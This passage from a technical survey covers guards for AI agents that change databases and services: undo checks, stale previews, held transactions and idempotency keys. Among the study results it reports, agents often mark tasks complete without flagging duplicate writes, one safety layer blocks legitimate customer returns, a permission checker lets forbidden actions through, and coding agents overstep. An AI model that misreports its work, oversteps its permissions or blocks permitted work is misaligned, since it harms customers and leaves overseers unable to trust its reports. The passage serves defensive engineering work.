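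Cordon needed about one approval per task instead of one per call. When the approver allowed everything, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. But Cordon can undo only changes that it has intercepted and held. It would treat a deletion in a remote customer database as an outside action, which it could delay but not reverse after letting the call through.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check whether an undo exists before the agent acts. A person first lists which tools reverse which others and what is lost in the process. Before each change, POLAR searches this list for a sequence of steps that would undo it, given the current data. Each step *u* gets a score φ(*u*) from 0 to 1, where a nearly exact inverse scores close to 1, a step with a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. The score of the whole sequence *π* is that of its weakest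 step:

φ(*π*) = min φ(*u*), taken over all steps *u* in *π*

POLAR blocks the change if it finds no complete sequence of undo steps or if the score is below 0.80. It doesn't run the steps, so a high score doesn't prove that they would work.

The researchers tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, using six mostly small models. Task scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but scores on the shop tasks fell by as much as 0.24. In the shop tasks, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers often have good reason to request.

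Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for an undo step. When the researchers removed nearly all the undo steps from the list, which made POLAR refuse almost every change, one model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. POLAR can estimate how hard a call would be to reverse, but it doesn't check whether the call is a mistake.

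### What nobody can undo

Suppose the cleanup also emails each customer to say their account has been closed. The company can restore the 212 accounts from the artifact, but it can't unsend the emails. It can apologize as a compensating action, but some customers may already have moved to a competitor. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to outsiders in R4 even if the sender can delete it afterwards, because people may already have read it. Disclosed data is also in R4, so making operations reversible doesn't protect against a bad bulk read. A supplier may refund a mistaken payment, but if it has already shipped the goods, someone has to pay to send them back.

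A delay is the closest thing to an undo for actions such as sending email. If a tool holds outgoing mail for an hour, someone can cancel it during that time, much as they could restore a soft-deleted record. An hour's delay is acceptable for a notice about closed accounts but not for a password reset.

Nobody can restore the time that a recovery takes either. PocketOS got its data back, but only after more than two days.

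After the data is restored, the agent's context may still contain statements about the undone state, as *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes, so the agent may act as if the deleted accounts were still gone. Rewinding the agent to an earlier point avoids this but can erase its record of the emails it sent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent restored this way can repeat external actions unless the software has recorded which ones already happened.

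### Whether easy undo invites carelessness

Critics object that people and agents will take less care if they think they can undo a mistake. Tests of Codex's permission checker hint at this, since it let through 15 forbidden actions that its output described as reversible or small.

Carelessness would have to make mistakes much more common to cancel out the benefit of good backups. In the earlier example, backups cut the expected loss from deleting 312 accounts from $31.20 to $3.12. If carelessness raises the chance of a mistake from 2% to 6%, the expected loss with backups is $9.36, less than a third of the loss without them.

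That assumes people notice the mistake before the backups expire. If the company notices late and recovers only half of its losses, the careless agent's expected loss is $46.80, which is more than a careful agent's expected loss without backups. A 48-hour delay is long enough to notice that a production volume was deleted, because the service stops working as soon as the volume is gone. It is much too short for the 212 customers, because the filter selected them for not having logged in all year.

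## Whether a preview still describes what the call will do

Preflight counts, dry runs and approvals all depend on the call making the change that was previewed. If someone approves a list of 312 test accounts, the data may have changed by the time the call runs, and the database may also run code that the list doesn't show. Experiments from 2026 show how the actual change can differ from the preview.

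### Two ways the customer cleanup can go wrong

Suppose the agent previews the deletion at 5 p.m. and the approver agrees to it at 9 the next morning. Overnight, someone trying the product through one of the test accounts signs up and pays. If the company's software changes that account's type to "customer", the filter now matches 311 accounts. A tool that uses the 312 saved identifiers without checking the accounts again deletes the paying customer's account too.

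The two-step delete would not go ahead, because the fingerprint of the matching identifiers has changed. But if nobody updates the account type, the filter still selects the same 312 identifiers, so the fingerprint stays the same and the tool deletes the customer.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it is much older than agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* names *Mind the Gap* as the first study devoted to it in language-model agents. The three fixes in that study, combined, lowered the share of flawed runs only from 12% to 8%.

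The second failure can happen even if no data changes overnight. The preflight count for `DELETE FROM customers WHERE type = 'test'` is 312, which covers only rows in the `customers` table. The database might also delete 900 linked orders, which is called a cascade. A trigger, meaning code that the database runs automatically after a change, might add 312 rows to a table of outgoing messages, and another program might then email everyone listed there.

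Agents often don't look for hazards that a request doesn't mention. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeTask, a benchmark of 1,295 harmless-looking business tasks in which a hazard is occasionally present and only a check reveals it. When a hazard was present, three small open models avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of episodes. A standard form of reinforcement learning made all three less safe, because every check slightly reduces the reward and hazards are rare.

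### When the data changes after the check

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured the first failure with a testbed called ShiftGuard. It has sixteen operations on infrastructure records, such as restarting a failed job, granting an approved role, or deleting a file that nothing refers to. While an operation is pending, another program changes the data. Each operation comes with both harmful changes, such as revoking the approval for a role, and harmless ones, such as updating an audit field.

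In the PostgreSQL test, the researchers forced the change into the gap between the check and the write:

| What the tool does | Harmful changes followed by an unsafe write | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| Writes without checking | 100% | 0% |
| Checks first, then writes | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses after any change it tracks in the database | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses if the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% |
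| Refuses if a stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% |

Checking before writing was unsafe in 45.5% of all trials, the same rate as not checking. That rate comes from the test's design, since 1,600 of the 3,520 trials for each method contained a harmful change. The check caught none of these changes because it ran before they happened.

In tests that didn't force the timing, sixteen programs each changed data 20 times a second while the agent paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. Writing without a check was unsafe in up to 66.0% of attempts. Checking first was unsafe in at most 0.2%, or one attempt in 400, because the tool checked after the pause and wrote a fraction of a millisecond later.

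So a late check is worth a great deal when the write is quick, but a bulk deletion often isn't. The two-step delete compares fingerprints once, then works through its batches. If that takes ten minutes, the last batch relies on a check that is ten minutes old. The tool can close the gap by repeating the conditions inside every deletion:

```
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id = ANY (:approved_ids)
  AND type = 'test'
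  AND NOT has_paid;
```

The database now checks each account at the time of deletion. Either of the last two lines will protect the customer who signed up overnight, provided the software has updated the column that line checks. The tool should then compare the number of deleted rows with the number it expected and, if they differ, either cancel the transaction or report the skipped account.

### Versions and conditions

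A version is a number on a record that goes up with every edit. It is the easiest guard to add because nobody has to decide in advance which edits matter, but for the same reason it blocks a lot of harmless work. At the heaviest load in the timed test, with 70% of the changes harmless, 33.5% of attempts completed safely with the version guard, compared with 77.8% with the condition guard and 3.5% with the guard that refused after any change.

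Bulk calls make this much worse, although ShiftGuard tested operations on single records only. If each record has a chance *q* of a harmless edit while the plan waits, the chance that at least one of *n* records changes is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* is 1% and edits are independent, the chance that at least one of the 312 accounts has changed is 96%. A tool that refuses the whole plan when any version has changed would refuse almost every plan of this size left overnight for approval.

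Terraform's saved plans have the same drawback because Terraform's check covers the whole record of the infrastructure. A reply in the forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan* explains that a plan can become stale without any meaningful change, for example after someone imports an existing resource into that record.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the alternative with a refund. An agent proposes to refund £80 under a limit of £100, then waits for approval. The refund is still fine if the customer changes their display name or the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or a colleague issues the refund first. In scripted tests, refusing on any version change made the agent replan in all 84,000 runs where the change was harmless. Rechecking only the stated conditions avoided replanning in all of those runs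 and blocked the action in all 126,000 runs where the change was harmful. The runs repeat just 15 cases, so they show that the method works as designed but are little evidence of how often such changes happen.

A condition guard catches only the hazards its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues deliberately left five hazards out of the conditions, including an approval that expires and a second key rotation that starts during the first. The condition guard missed all five in every trial. The two simpler guards caught the three hazards that changed the record itself, but missed the two that involved tables neither guard tracked.

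One of those two was a file that a new job started using just before its deletion. The researchers changed the deletion so that it would go ahead only if no job referred to the file. This worked if the reference was already saved when the deletion began. When the two operations overlapped, the tool still deleted the file in all 100 trials, because the deletion could read data from before the reference was added. The problem went away only when both programs had to lock the file's record first. The lock added little time, raising the median for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds, but every program that can add a reference has to take it.

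For customers and orders, the database can do that locking itself if a foreign key forbids deleting a customer who has orders. If the foreign key cascades instead, the database deletes the new order along with the customer.

Conditions stored in another system are harder to enforce. In the refund example, a separate policy service may hold the limit, and changing the limit doesn't change the order. ShiftGuard included a check against an outside authorization service, and 9.1% of trials were unsafe when a revocation arrived between the check and the write. The final write has to verify the outside decision too, for example through a token that the service can cancel.

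### Approvals go stale too

An agent's own writes can invalidate an approval. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), five models each sent two approved writes in one message. The first write changed the record's version, so the approval for the second no longer applied. The second write still went through in all five cases under ordinary execution, but a check at the moment of writing blocked it every time. The study also found that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, keeps approvals without expiry or withdrawal. The tool itself therefore has to check whether the approver has withdrawn approval before it deletes anything.

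The tool also has to store the version rather than rely on the model to supply it. When ShiftGuard used a version supplied by the model, 4.9% of replayed decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software stored the version. In a later run with six models, the rate ranged from 0.1% for a larger Gemma model to 31.7% for a small Llama model. A fingerprint saved in the plan avoids this problem because the agent never has to copy it.

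A refusal should name the condition that failed. "Account 204 has paid an invoice since the preview" is a much better message than "plan is stale". Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different messages after a block, in cases where trying again was never safe. The models tried again 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown possibly outdated data. Attaching the current data lowered the rate to 26.6%. Adding that a condition had failed lowered it to 5.2%, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6%.

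### When the call does more than its text shows

None of these guards detects hidden effects. If the trigger that queues emails already existed when the preview ran, the versions match and the conditions hold, so the call still goes ahead.

A better reviewer can't catch an effect that isn't visible before the call runs. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 38 pairs of calls that looked identical before execution, but one call in each pair had a hidden effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them, approving 8 pairs and denying or escalating the other 30. Each approval therefore let a hidden effect through, and each refusal also stopped a good call. A person with the same information would face the same choice.

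An easy improvement is to put the missing information in the tool's description. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for agents, does this for database triggers, listing the conditions they enforce and the changes they make. An agent that reads "deleting a customer also queues an email" can at least mention the email. However, someone may later add a trigger without updating the description.

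The alternative is to run the command and look at what it did before making it permanent. Zhang and colleagues built a system called EffectMatch that does this. Their example is invoice 4711:

1. The application writes down the approved outcome, which is that the invoice changes from "pending" to "paid" and nothing else changes.
2. EffectMatch checks that the approval is still current and unused, and locks the tables it covers.
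3. It runs the agent's command inside a transaction without committing. Extra triggers record every write, including writes that other triggers make.
4. It compares the recorded changes with the approved outcome. If they match, it commits. Otherwise it cancels the transaction.

In the example, an existing trigger also inserts a notification when the command marks the invoice as paid. The command reports success, and reading the invoice back would show it as paid, but EffectMatch detects the extra change and cancels both. The invoice stays pending and no notification remains.

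The comparison has to include values as well as counts. One test task imports 200 customers. If one customer's name is altered, the count stays the same, and the preview "200 rows inserted" fits both the correct import and the altered one. EffectMatch can reject the altered import because the researchers calculated the requested rows from the source records beforehand and gave them to it as the approved outcome.

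### The results on 206 tasks

The largest test replayed 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks three times each. The researchers ran them correctly, then with a write left out, then with a write repeated. They compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with a simpler system that discards the work whenever a tool reports an error:

| Result, out of 618 runs | Direct execution | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
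|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs that ended in the right state | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved after a missing write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved after a repeated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Many of the altered runs did no harm, because the missing or repeated write made no difference to the final state, and EffectMatch let those runs through. Discarding runs on error also discarded 21 correct ones in which the agent had recovered from an error, and it stopped none of the harmful repetitions, because none produced an error.

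The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because the approved outcome for each task was the saved result of an earlier correct run. The test therefore covers only whether EffectMatch can compare two results. It is harder to specify the approved outcome for a new task, when a company has no correct run to copy.

For twelve of the business tasks and three database tasks, the researchers worked out the approved outcome by hand from the request and the starting data. EffectMatch rejected all 144 faulty runs on these tasks and accepted all the correct ones. Nine of the database runs had a hidden extra write, and a rule that inspected the SQL text accepted all nine.

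But the requests in the twelve business tasks left no choices open, whereas "Clean up the test accounts" leaves the main choice open. If the company derives the approved outcome from the loose filter, that outcome will list 1,140 customers, the transaction will delete exactly those customers, and EffectMatch will commit. Holding the transaction allows a check that the result matches the approved outcome, but whether that outcome was right depends on the person or rule that produced it.

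### Effects outside the database

EffectMatch can cancel a change only if the service lets it hold the change first, as PostgreSQL does. On GitHub, where teams store code and track issues, it could only send the request and read the issue afterwards. It checked five fields, including the title and the labels. In all 40 runs where someone else altered the title, EffectMatch detected the change and stopped the next step of the task, but the altered title remained. It also stopped when it couldn't read the issue back.

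If a payment request times out and the service offers no reliable way to look up the result, EffectMatch records the outcome as unknown and blocks any action that depends on it. This prevents the uncertain payment from leading to further mistakes, but a person still has to find out whether the money moved.

Before it starts, EffectMatch checks PostgreSQL for ways a command could reach another database, the network or the host computer, and it refuses to run if it finds one that it can neither observe nor block. *Matoi* (2026), another design for authorizing agents' actions, gives an example of what such a search can miss. A hidden feature flag makes one run of a workflow export customer data when earlier runs didn't. A check at the export service can still stop the data from leaving, but the claim that the approval covered the whole workflow is false. Webhooks and later jobs need their own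 checks for the same reason.

When a transaction adds an email to a table of outgoing messages, canceling the transaction removes the row before anyone sends the email. Canceling can't undo a trigger's direct call to the mail service, so companies that want reliable previews have a good reason to prefer the table.

### Which previews survive, and what they cost

| Design | Selected record changes | New record in another table | Hidden effect in the database | Main cost |
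|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count or sample at preview only | Misses | Misses | Misses | Almost nothing |
| Fingerprint of identifiers | Catches it if the selection changes | Misses | Misses | A new preview when the selection changes |
| Version of each record | Catches | Misses | Misses | Frequent refusals over harmless edits |
| Conditions inside the write | Catches it if someone listed the condition | Needs a shared lock | Misses | Working out the conditions |
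| Held transaction with an approved outcome | Catches | Catches it in the tables covered | Catches | Writing the outcome, and locking tables |

Small operations take little extra computing time. On 18 of the business tasks, EffectMatch typically took 4.35 times as long as direct execution but added only about one millisecond. Checking for uncontrolled routes out of PostgreSQL raised the median time for a small operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. Before and after the command, the prototype also reads every table it covers, which meant 11 to 13 tables in the database tasks. This is fine for 50,000 customers but could be slow for a billion log entries.

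The locks are a bigger concern, because other programs can't change the locked tables until the transaction ends. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) mentions transactions that held locks while idle, waiting for calls to outside services. Lyu and colleagues also reject holding a transaction open during long pauses, such as an overnight approval.

The company can avoid the wait by running the deletion twice. At 5 p.m. the tool deletes the test accounts inside a transaction, records every change, and rolls back. The approver sees that the call would remove 312 customers and 900 orders and queue 312 emails. At 9 a.m. the tool repeats the deletion in a new transaction, with the payment condition included, and commits only if the changes match the approved record. If the new customer has placed an order overnight, the deletion cascades to 901 orders and the tool rolls back.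 Each transaction holds its locks for only seconds.

Neither study tested this combination. As in any rehearsal, a trigger that contacts an outside service will do so during the rehearsal at 5 p.m., before anyone has approved anything. The tool should refuse the rehearsal in that case, as Kubernetes does with dry runs.

Conditions inside the write are probably enough for a small change that is easy to undo, since they add well under a millisecond and block little harmless work. A deletion that cascades through customer orders justifies holding the transaction open, provided someone who understands the data writes down what should change.

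## Whether the model or the tool should prevent repeated writes

A write that matches its preview can still do damage if the reply gets lost and the agent sends the request again. Some people would rely on the model to check what happened before it resends anything, while others would design the tool so that resending is harmless and the agent doesn't need to know what happened.

### One batch of 1,000 invoices

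Suppose an agent sends 1,000 invoices of $100 each in one call. The service creates 500 of them, then the connection fails and the call times out. The agent would see the same timeout if the service had created none of the invoices, or all of them, or if it were still working through the list. The agent can repeat the batch, give up, or list the existing invoices and send only the missing ones:

| At the time of the timeout | Repeat the batch | Give up | Send only the missing ones |
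|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing created | Correct | 1,000 missing | Correct |
| 500 created, service stopped | 500 duplicates | 500 missing | Correct |
| All 1,000 created | 1,000 duplicates | Correct | Correct |
| 500 created, service still running | 1,000 duplicates | Correct | 500 duplicates |

If the service stopped at 500 invoices, repeating the batch bills $50,000 twice, and giving up leaves $50,000 unbilled. The agent can avoid both errors by checking which invoices exist and sending only the missing ones, unless the service is still running. In that case, an agent that finds 500 invoices sends the other 500 while the service also creates them, which produces 500 duplicates. If the agent checks earlier, when only 100 invoices exist, it produces 900 duplicates.

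An agent can avoid billing anyone twice by never resending a request, or avoid missing anyone by resending each request until it gets a reply. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that either guarantee is fairly simple to provide, but that making something happen exactly once is harder.

Accounting software has this problem today. Apideck's *Xero — Accounting API*, a guide to connecting with the accounting service Xero, warns that if a request to create a batch of invoices times out, Xero may have created some or all of them without returning their identifiers. It advises listing the invoices before retrying. A request can contain at most 20 invoices, so one timeout leaves at most 20 in doubt. But sending 1,000 invoices takes at least 50 requests, and any of them can time out.

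Listing records can also mislead an agent. By default, Xero returns supplier bills starting with the least recently updated, so a bill created a moment ago is on the last page. An agent that reads only the first page will conclude that the bill doesn't exist.

### Writes that are safe to repeat

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same result as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "overdue" is idempotent, but adding 10% to a price is not. A tool can often make a price change idempotent by writing the final value, such as 220, instead of applying the percentage increase. An update plan should store that value anyway. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* lists permanently shutting down a server as idempotent by default. Shopify also treats most of its updates and deletions as idempotent but warns of exceptions.

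Deleting a list of 312 accounts twice is harmless, because the second call finds nothing to delete. Repeating a delete that selects records by filter may do damage, because other records may have started to match since the first call. A repeated update can also overwrite changes other people have made since the first call. For example, if a call marks accounts as "overdue" and a customer pays before it is repeated, the second call changes that customer's status from "paid" back to "overdue", unless the write includes a condition that prevents this.

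Creating records is the hardest case. Unless the service can detect a repeat, each successful call creates another invoice or sends another email.

### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key gives the service that way. Payment companies such as Stripe, Adyen and PayPal already use such keys, and Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, have drafted an internet standard for them. The details vary between services, but a typical exchange goes like this:

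1. Before the first attempt, the client (the software making the request) creates a unique key, often a long random string, and saves it.
2. The client sends the key with the request. The service records the key and a fingerprint of the contents, carries out the request, and stores the result.
3. If the same key arrives again with the same contents, the service returns the stored result and does nothing else. If the original request is still running, the service returns an error, and the client should wait.
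4. If the same key arrives with different contents, the service refuses the request.
5. After a set period the service discards the key, and any later request that uses it counts as new.

The service has to check for the key and record it in one indivisible step. *Your Idempotency Check Has a Race in It* (Dominte, 2026) describes two copies of a message arriving half a millisecond apart. The service looks up the key for both before storing it for either, so it processes both.

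The refusal in step 4 is useful because an agent may reword an invoice between attempts. The agent then gets an error instead of creating a second invoice, provided it doesn't respond by making up a new key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that a new key can start a second operation.

Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours. If callers still have no answer after that, Stripe advises them to stop retrying, whether with the old key or a new one, and find out what happened. For transactions in Amazon's DynamoDB database, a key lasts only ten minutes after the request finishes.

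### Keys for a whole batch

A single ordinary idempotency key isn't enough to finish the half-finished invoice batch. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of Stripe's API stores the result of a request even if it's a server error. If an invoice service did the same for batches, every retry with the same key would return the same error, and retrying would never send the last 500 invoices.

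One solution is an all-or-nothing batch, which can't stop halfway. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB Transactions* describes an operation that does this for up to 100 writes, so 1,000 invoices would need at least ten of these operations, each with its own key. But AWS advises against using this operation for bulk loading and recommends another, which can complete some writes while others fail.

Another option is to give every invoice its own key, as Merge's *Idempotency for Accounting POST requests* recommends. The client can then resend all 1,000 invoices, and the service creates only the 500 that are missing. The key should be built from fixed information, such as the billing period and the customer number. If it were built from the invoice's position in the list, an agent that rebuilt the list in a different order would attach the keys to the wrong customers.

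The service can also accept a resumable key, recording how far the batch got and continuing from there on a retry. The second version of Stripe's API works roughly this way, finishing failed or partly failed work when it can.

PayPal accepts up to 15,000 payments in one call, with one identifier for the batch. If a sender reuses the identifier within 30 days, PayPal rejects the request and returns a link to the original batch, where the sender can check its status.

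Preventing repeated writes doesn't help if the batch was wrong to begin with. If a batch bills the wrong 1,000 customers, an idempotency key only stops the service from billing them again.

### The LIMBO study

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested whether agents avoid duplicate writes themselves or need help from the tool. Its testbed, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and a database. Agents carried out office tasks, such as billing several customers and notifying the finance team, and each instruction asked for every action to happen exactly once. LIMBO disrupted a chosen write in one of twelve ways and counted the real effects in a ledger the agent couldn't see. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it, because the customer had still paid twice.

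The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most episodes ran in a minimal harness, and some ran in a production harness (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or OpenAI's Codex CLI).

When the service completed the write but the reply was missing, the six frontier models duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before resending. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. Duplicates were more common when the service returned a server error after completing the write, occurring in 8% of episodes for the frontier models and 47% for the weaker ones.

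When the request was still in flight, meaning it would take effect only after the timeout, the frontier models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, found nothing, and published again. The original then appeared, 90 seconds after the agent sent it. GPT-6 Astra did best, duplicating the request in 25% of in-flight episodes, and in one run it asked a human operator instead of guessing.

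When the network delivered a request twice, the frontier models' rate was 74%. The agent gets a normal success message, so it has no reason to check anything. Eight of the nine models had rates of 74% or 75%, which suggests the figure mostly reflects how many of the test's writes had no protection against repeats.

Agents sometimes duplicated fewer writes when they couldn't check whether a write had taken effect. In episodes where the write had taken effect or later would, frontier models duplicated 13% of unprotected writes when they had no list to check, 28% when they had an up-to-date list, and 31% when the list lagged behind. Without a list, the agents asked the operator in 87% of episodes, whereas with one they trusted what it showed.

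### Why looking isn't enough and keys are

Li proves that no agent can solve the in-flight case just by checking. The network may have lost the request, so that it will never take effect, or the request may take effect after a delay *δ*. Until that delay has passed, every check shows a timeout and no record either way.

An agent that reliably finishes the job has to resend the lost request at some point, say within a time *T*. It has seen exactly the same evidence in the other situation, so it resends there too. If the list of records lags by *λ*, there will be a duplicate whenever

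*δ* > *T* + *λ*

because the original request takes effect after the agent has resent it. The agent can avoid this by never resending, but then it fails whenever the network really did lose the request. A more intelligent model faces the same choice, because the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet.

The second proof shows that a write takes effect exactly once if the agent resends it with the same key until it gets a reply. This assumes that the service carries out at most one request per key, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch. The delayed original, the retry and any copies made by the network all carry the same key, so at most one of them takes effect. At least one does because the agent keeps sending until the service confirms the write.

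This argument holds only if the service still stores the key. DynamoDB keeps keys for ten minutes, so an original request that arrived an hour after a successful retry would count as new and create a duplicate.

### What happened when every write accepted a key

In LIMBO's standard setup, only 2 of the 11 kinds of write that needed a key accepted one. Li then changed the tools so that all of them did, and reran the tasks with three of the frontier models and one weaker one:

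| Fault | Duplicates, standard tools | Duplicates, keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the write succeeded | 21% | 6% |
| Batch half finished | 25% | 0% |
| Request still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Across all the faults, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes without any instruction beyond the tool's description.

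The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused the keys. During the in-flight episodes, agents retried a write with its original key 432 times and never created a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to a duplicate. An agent changed the key for the retry in two cases, for example by adding "-retry1", and created a duplicate both times.

Waiting is an alternative if the delay is short and known. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got exactly one effect in 99% of episodes, compared with 91% for keys. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour worked in 84% of episodes and took an average of 50 simulated minutes, while keys worked in 92% and took less than one minute. Few services publish a maximum delay, so an agent usually can't know how long to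 wait.

### Who should keep track of the key

Agents sometimes omit or change keys, so the software around the model is a better place to create and store them. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), which tests single decisions after a timeout, gives another reason. It counts a retry as justified only if the original key protects it, or if there is proof that the first attempt failed and can't take effect later. The test gave models the valid key and, in some prompts, an extra line containing a useless second key.

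When that line called the useless key a "candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when the line called the same useless key an "alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The tasks were artificial and the models ran with reasoning turned off, but a company can avoid the risk altogether by not letting the model pick the key.

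Software can also compute the key. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) derive it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time. The model then can't forget the key, but the software will compute a different one if the model rewords an invoice or the retry falls into the next time period. A key made from the billing period and customer number would stay the same in both cases.

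### Why a restarted agent may send a new key

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier state after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve of these frameworks and coding agents and found reports of problems with side effects in all of them. In LangGraph, tools ran again when an agent resumed. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. None of the twelve guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

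The survey collected bug reports, so it can't show how often this happens. Not every report concerns a duplicate. Cursor's entry, for example, is about an undo that also reverted other agents' work.

The paper's main example is an agent that sends Bob $500 and makes up a random reference number for the transfer. The agent then crashes, and the framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent no longer has a record of the payment or the number, so it writes the request again with a new number. The bank treats this as a new transfer, and Bob gets $1,000.

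Protections against duplicates rely on a program sending an identical request after a restart, which an ordinary program can be written to do. A model writes the request again, and the text can change even with the model's randomness setting at zero, because of rounding differences in the hardware.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. The payment went through twice in each of the 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. They also point out that Bob could cause the crash on purpose if he runs one of the tools the agent uses.

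This is a small test of one model, but the cause is simple enough that other agents probably have the same problem. The fix is to create the key before the checkpoint and store it outside the conversation. Stripe likewise tells developers to save the key if their program might restart between attempts. *ACRFence* proposes a more elaborate fix, not yet tested, in which a second model compares each call after a restore with a log of earlier ones and returns the recorded result if it finds a match.

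When a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, software has to risk either repeating a write or missing it. An AWS toolkit for long-running programs repeats any interrupted step by default, but AWS recommends an at-most-once setting for charging a card or sending a text message. With that setting, a crash can leave a customer uncharged, which is usually easier to fix than charging them twice.

### Retries below the model and reports above it

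A harness can also cause more duplicate writes. Many software libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout. When Li added such retries beneath the model, the share of episodes in which the write took effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the software sent the duplicate before the model received an error.

Another software layer came with an assurance that it would check before any repeated write. With GPT-6 Sol, this assurance raised the rate of duplicate writes sent while the first request was still in flight from 50% to 71%. The model's requests to the operator for help fell from 12% of those episodes to 3%. The software was no more able than the model to detect a request in flight.

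Apart from such additions, the choice of harness barely mattered, with duplicate rates between 26% and 30% across the minimal harness and the three production ones. Overeager Coding Agents, by contrast, found that the product affected overstepping more than the model did. The harnesses compared here all used the same tools and nearly the same instructions, which would reduce any difference between them.

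The agent's final report is a poor way to find duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes had a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Some of these reports were reasonable, since an agent can't know that the network delivered its request twice. To find duplicates, a company should wait until any delayed requests have had time to arrive, then compare the invoices in the accounting system with the list it meant to send.

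### What tests on simulated services can settle

For requests that are still in flight or delivered twice, the evidence supports putting the protection in the tool. The proof about checking applies to any service with delayed requests, real or simulated, so better models won't remove the need for idempotency keys. Even when simulated software could see requests in flight, writes took effect exactly once in only 87% of episodes with the standard tools, mainly because nothing on the agent's side can stop the network from delivering a request twice.

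The model's judgment still matters when a service accepts no keys, which Li suspects is more common in reality than in LIMBO. If a reply is lost, a careful agent can check whether the action happened and ask for help if it can't tell. The agent's care depends partly on the prompt. When Li removed the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, duplicates that a check could have prevented rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models, but only from 4% to 7% for the frontier models.

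Li chose the faults and delays in the simulation, so the results don't show how often each fault happens in practice. Suppose a company's agents get 1,000 timeouts a year on writes without keys. Using LIMBO's duplicate rates of 56% for requests still in flight and 0.5% for the rest, frontier models would create about 11 duplicates if 1% of the requests were in flight, and about 172 if 30% were.

LIMBO's keys also worked perfectly, but a real service may have the flaw that Dominte describes or may discard keys too soon. The simulated operator always answered correctly within 15 minutes, which few companies could promise at night.

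The evidence is most limited for large batches. LIMBO's only batch task inserts four database rows, and the fault stops it after two. Resumable keys prevented every duplicate in that task. But to resume a batch of 1,000 invoices, a service must record its progress correctly after each one, even if it crashes between creating an invoice and recording it.

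## Whether the model, the permissions or the database decides the loss

A company that connects an agent to a database chooses the model, the permissions and often the database itself, usually without knowing which choice matters most. Kaya and colleagues tried to measure this in October 2026, and publicly registered their hypotheses and decision rules before running the experiments.

In the first part of the study, scripts, not models, apply 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting every row, to four relational databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. In the second part, six small open-weight models carry out tasks on nine databases in 9,468 trials. Besides relational databases, the nine include Valkey, which stores values under keys, Kafka, which keeps streams of messages in named topics, and OpenSearch, a search engine.

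### How the study measures loss

Each database holds production and staging data for the same invented shop. Every 50th record in each production data set carries a legal-hold mark, which makes it a protected row. A trial counts as a permanent loss if a protected row disappears or changes without the task calling for it, and the database's own undo can't restore it. The researchers test the undo with a recovery drill, such as trying to restore a dropped table.

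The marks detect bulk damage well but often miss small mistakes. If an agent deletes *n* records at random, the chance that none of them is marked is about 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 82% for 10 records and 0.2% for 312. In one task, five bad orders kept breaking a nightly revenue report. In 19 of 612 trials, agents deleted production orders without touching a marked one, and the main results leave those deletions out.

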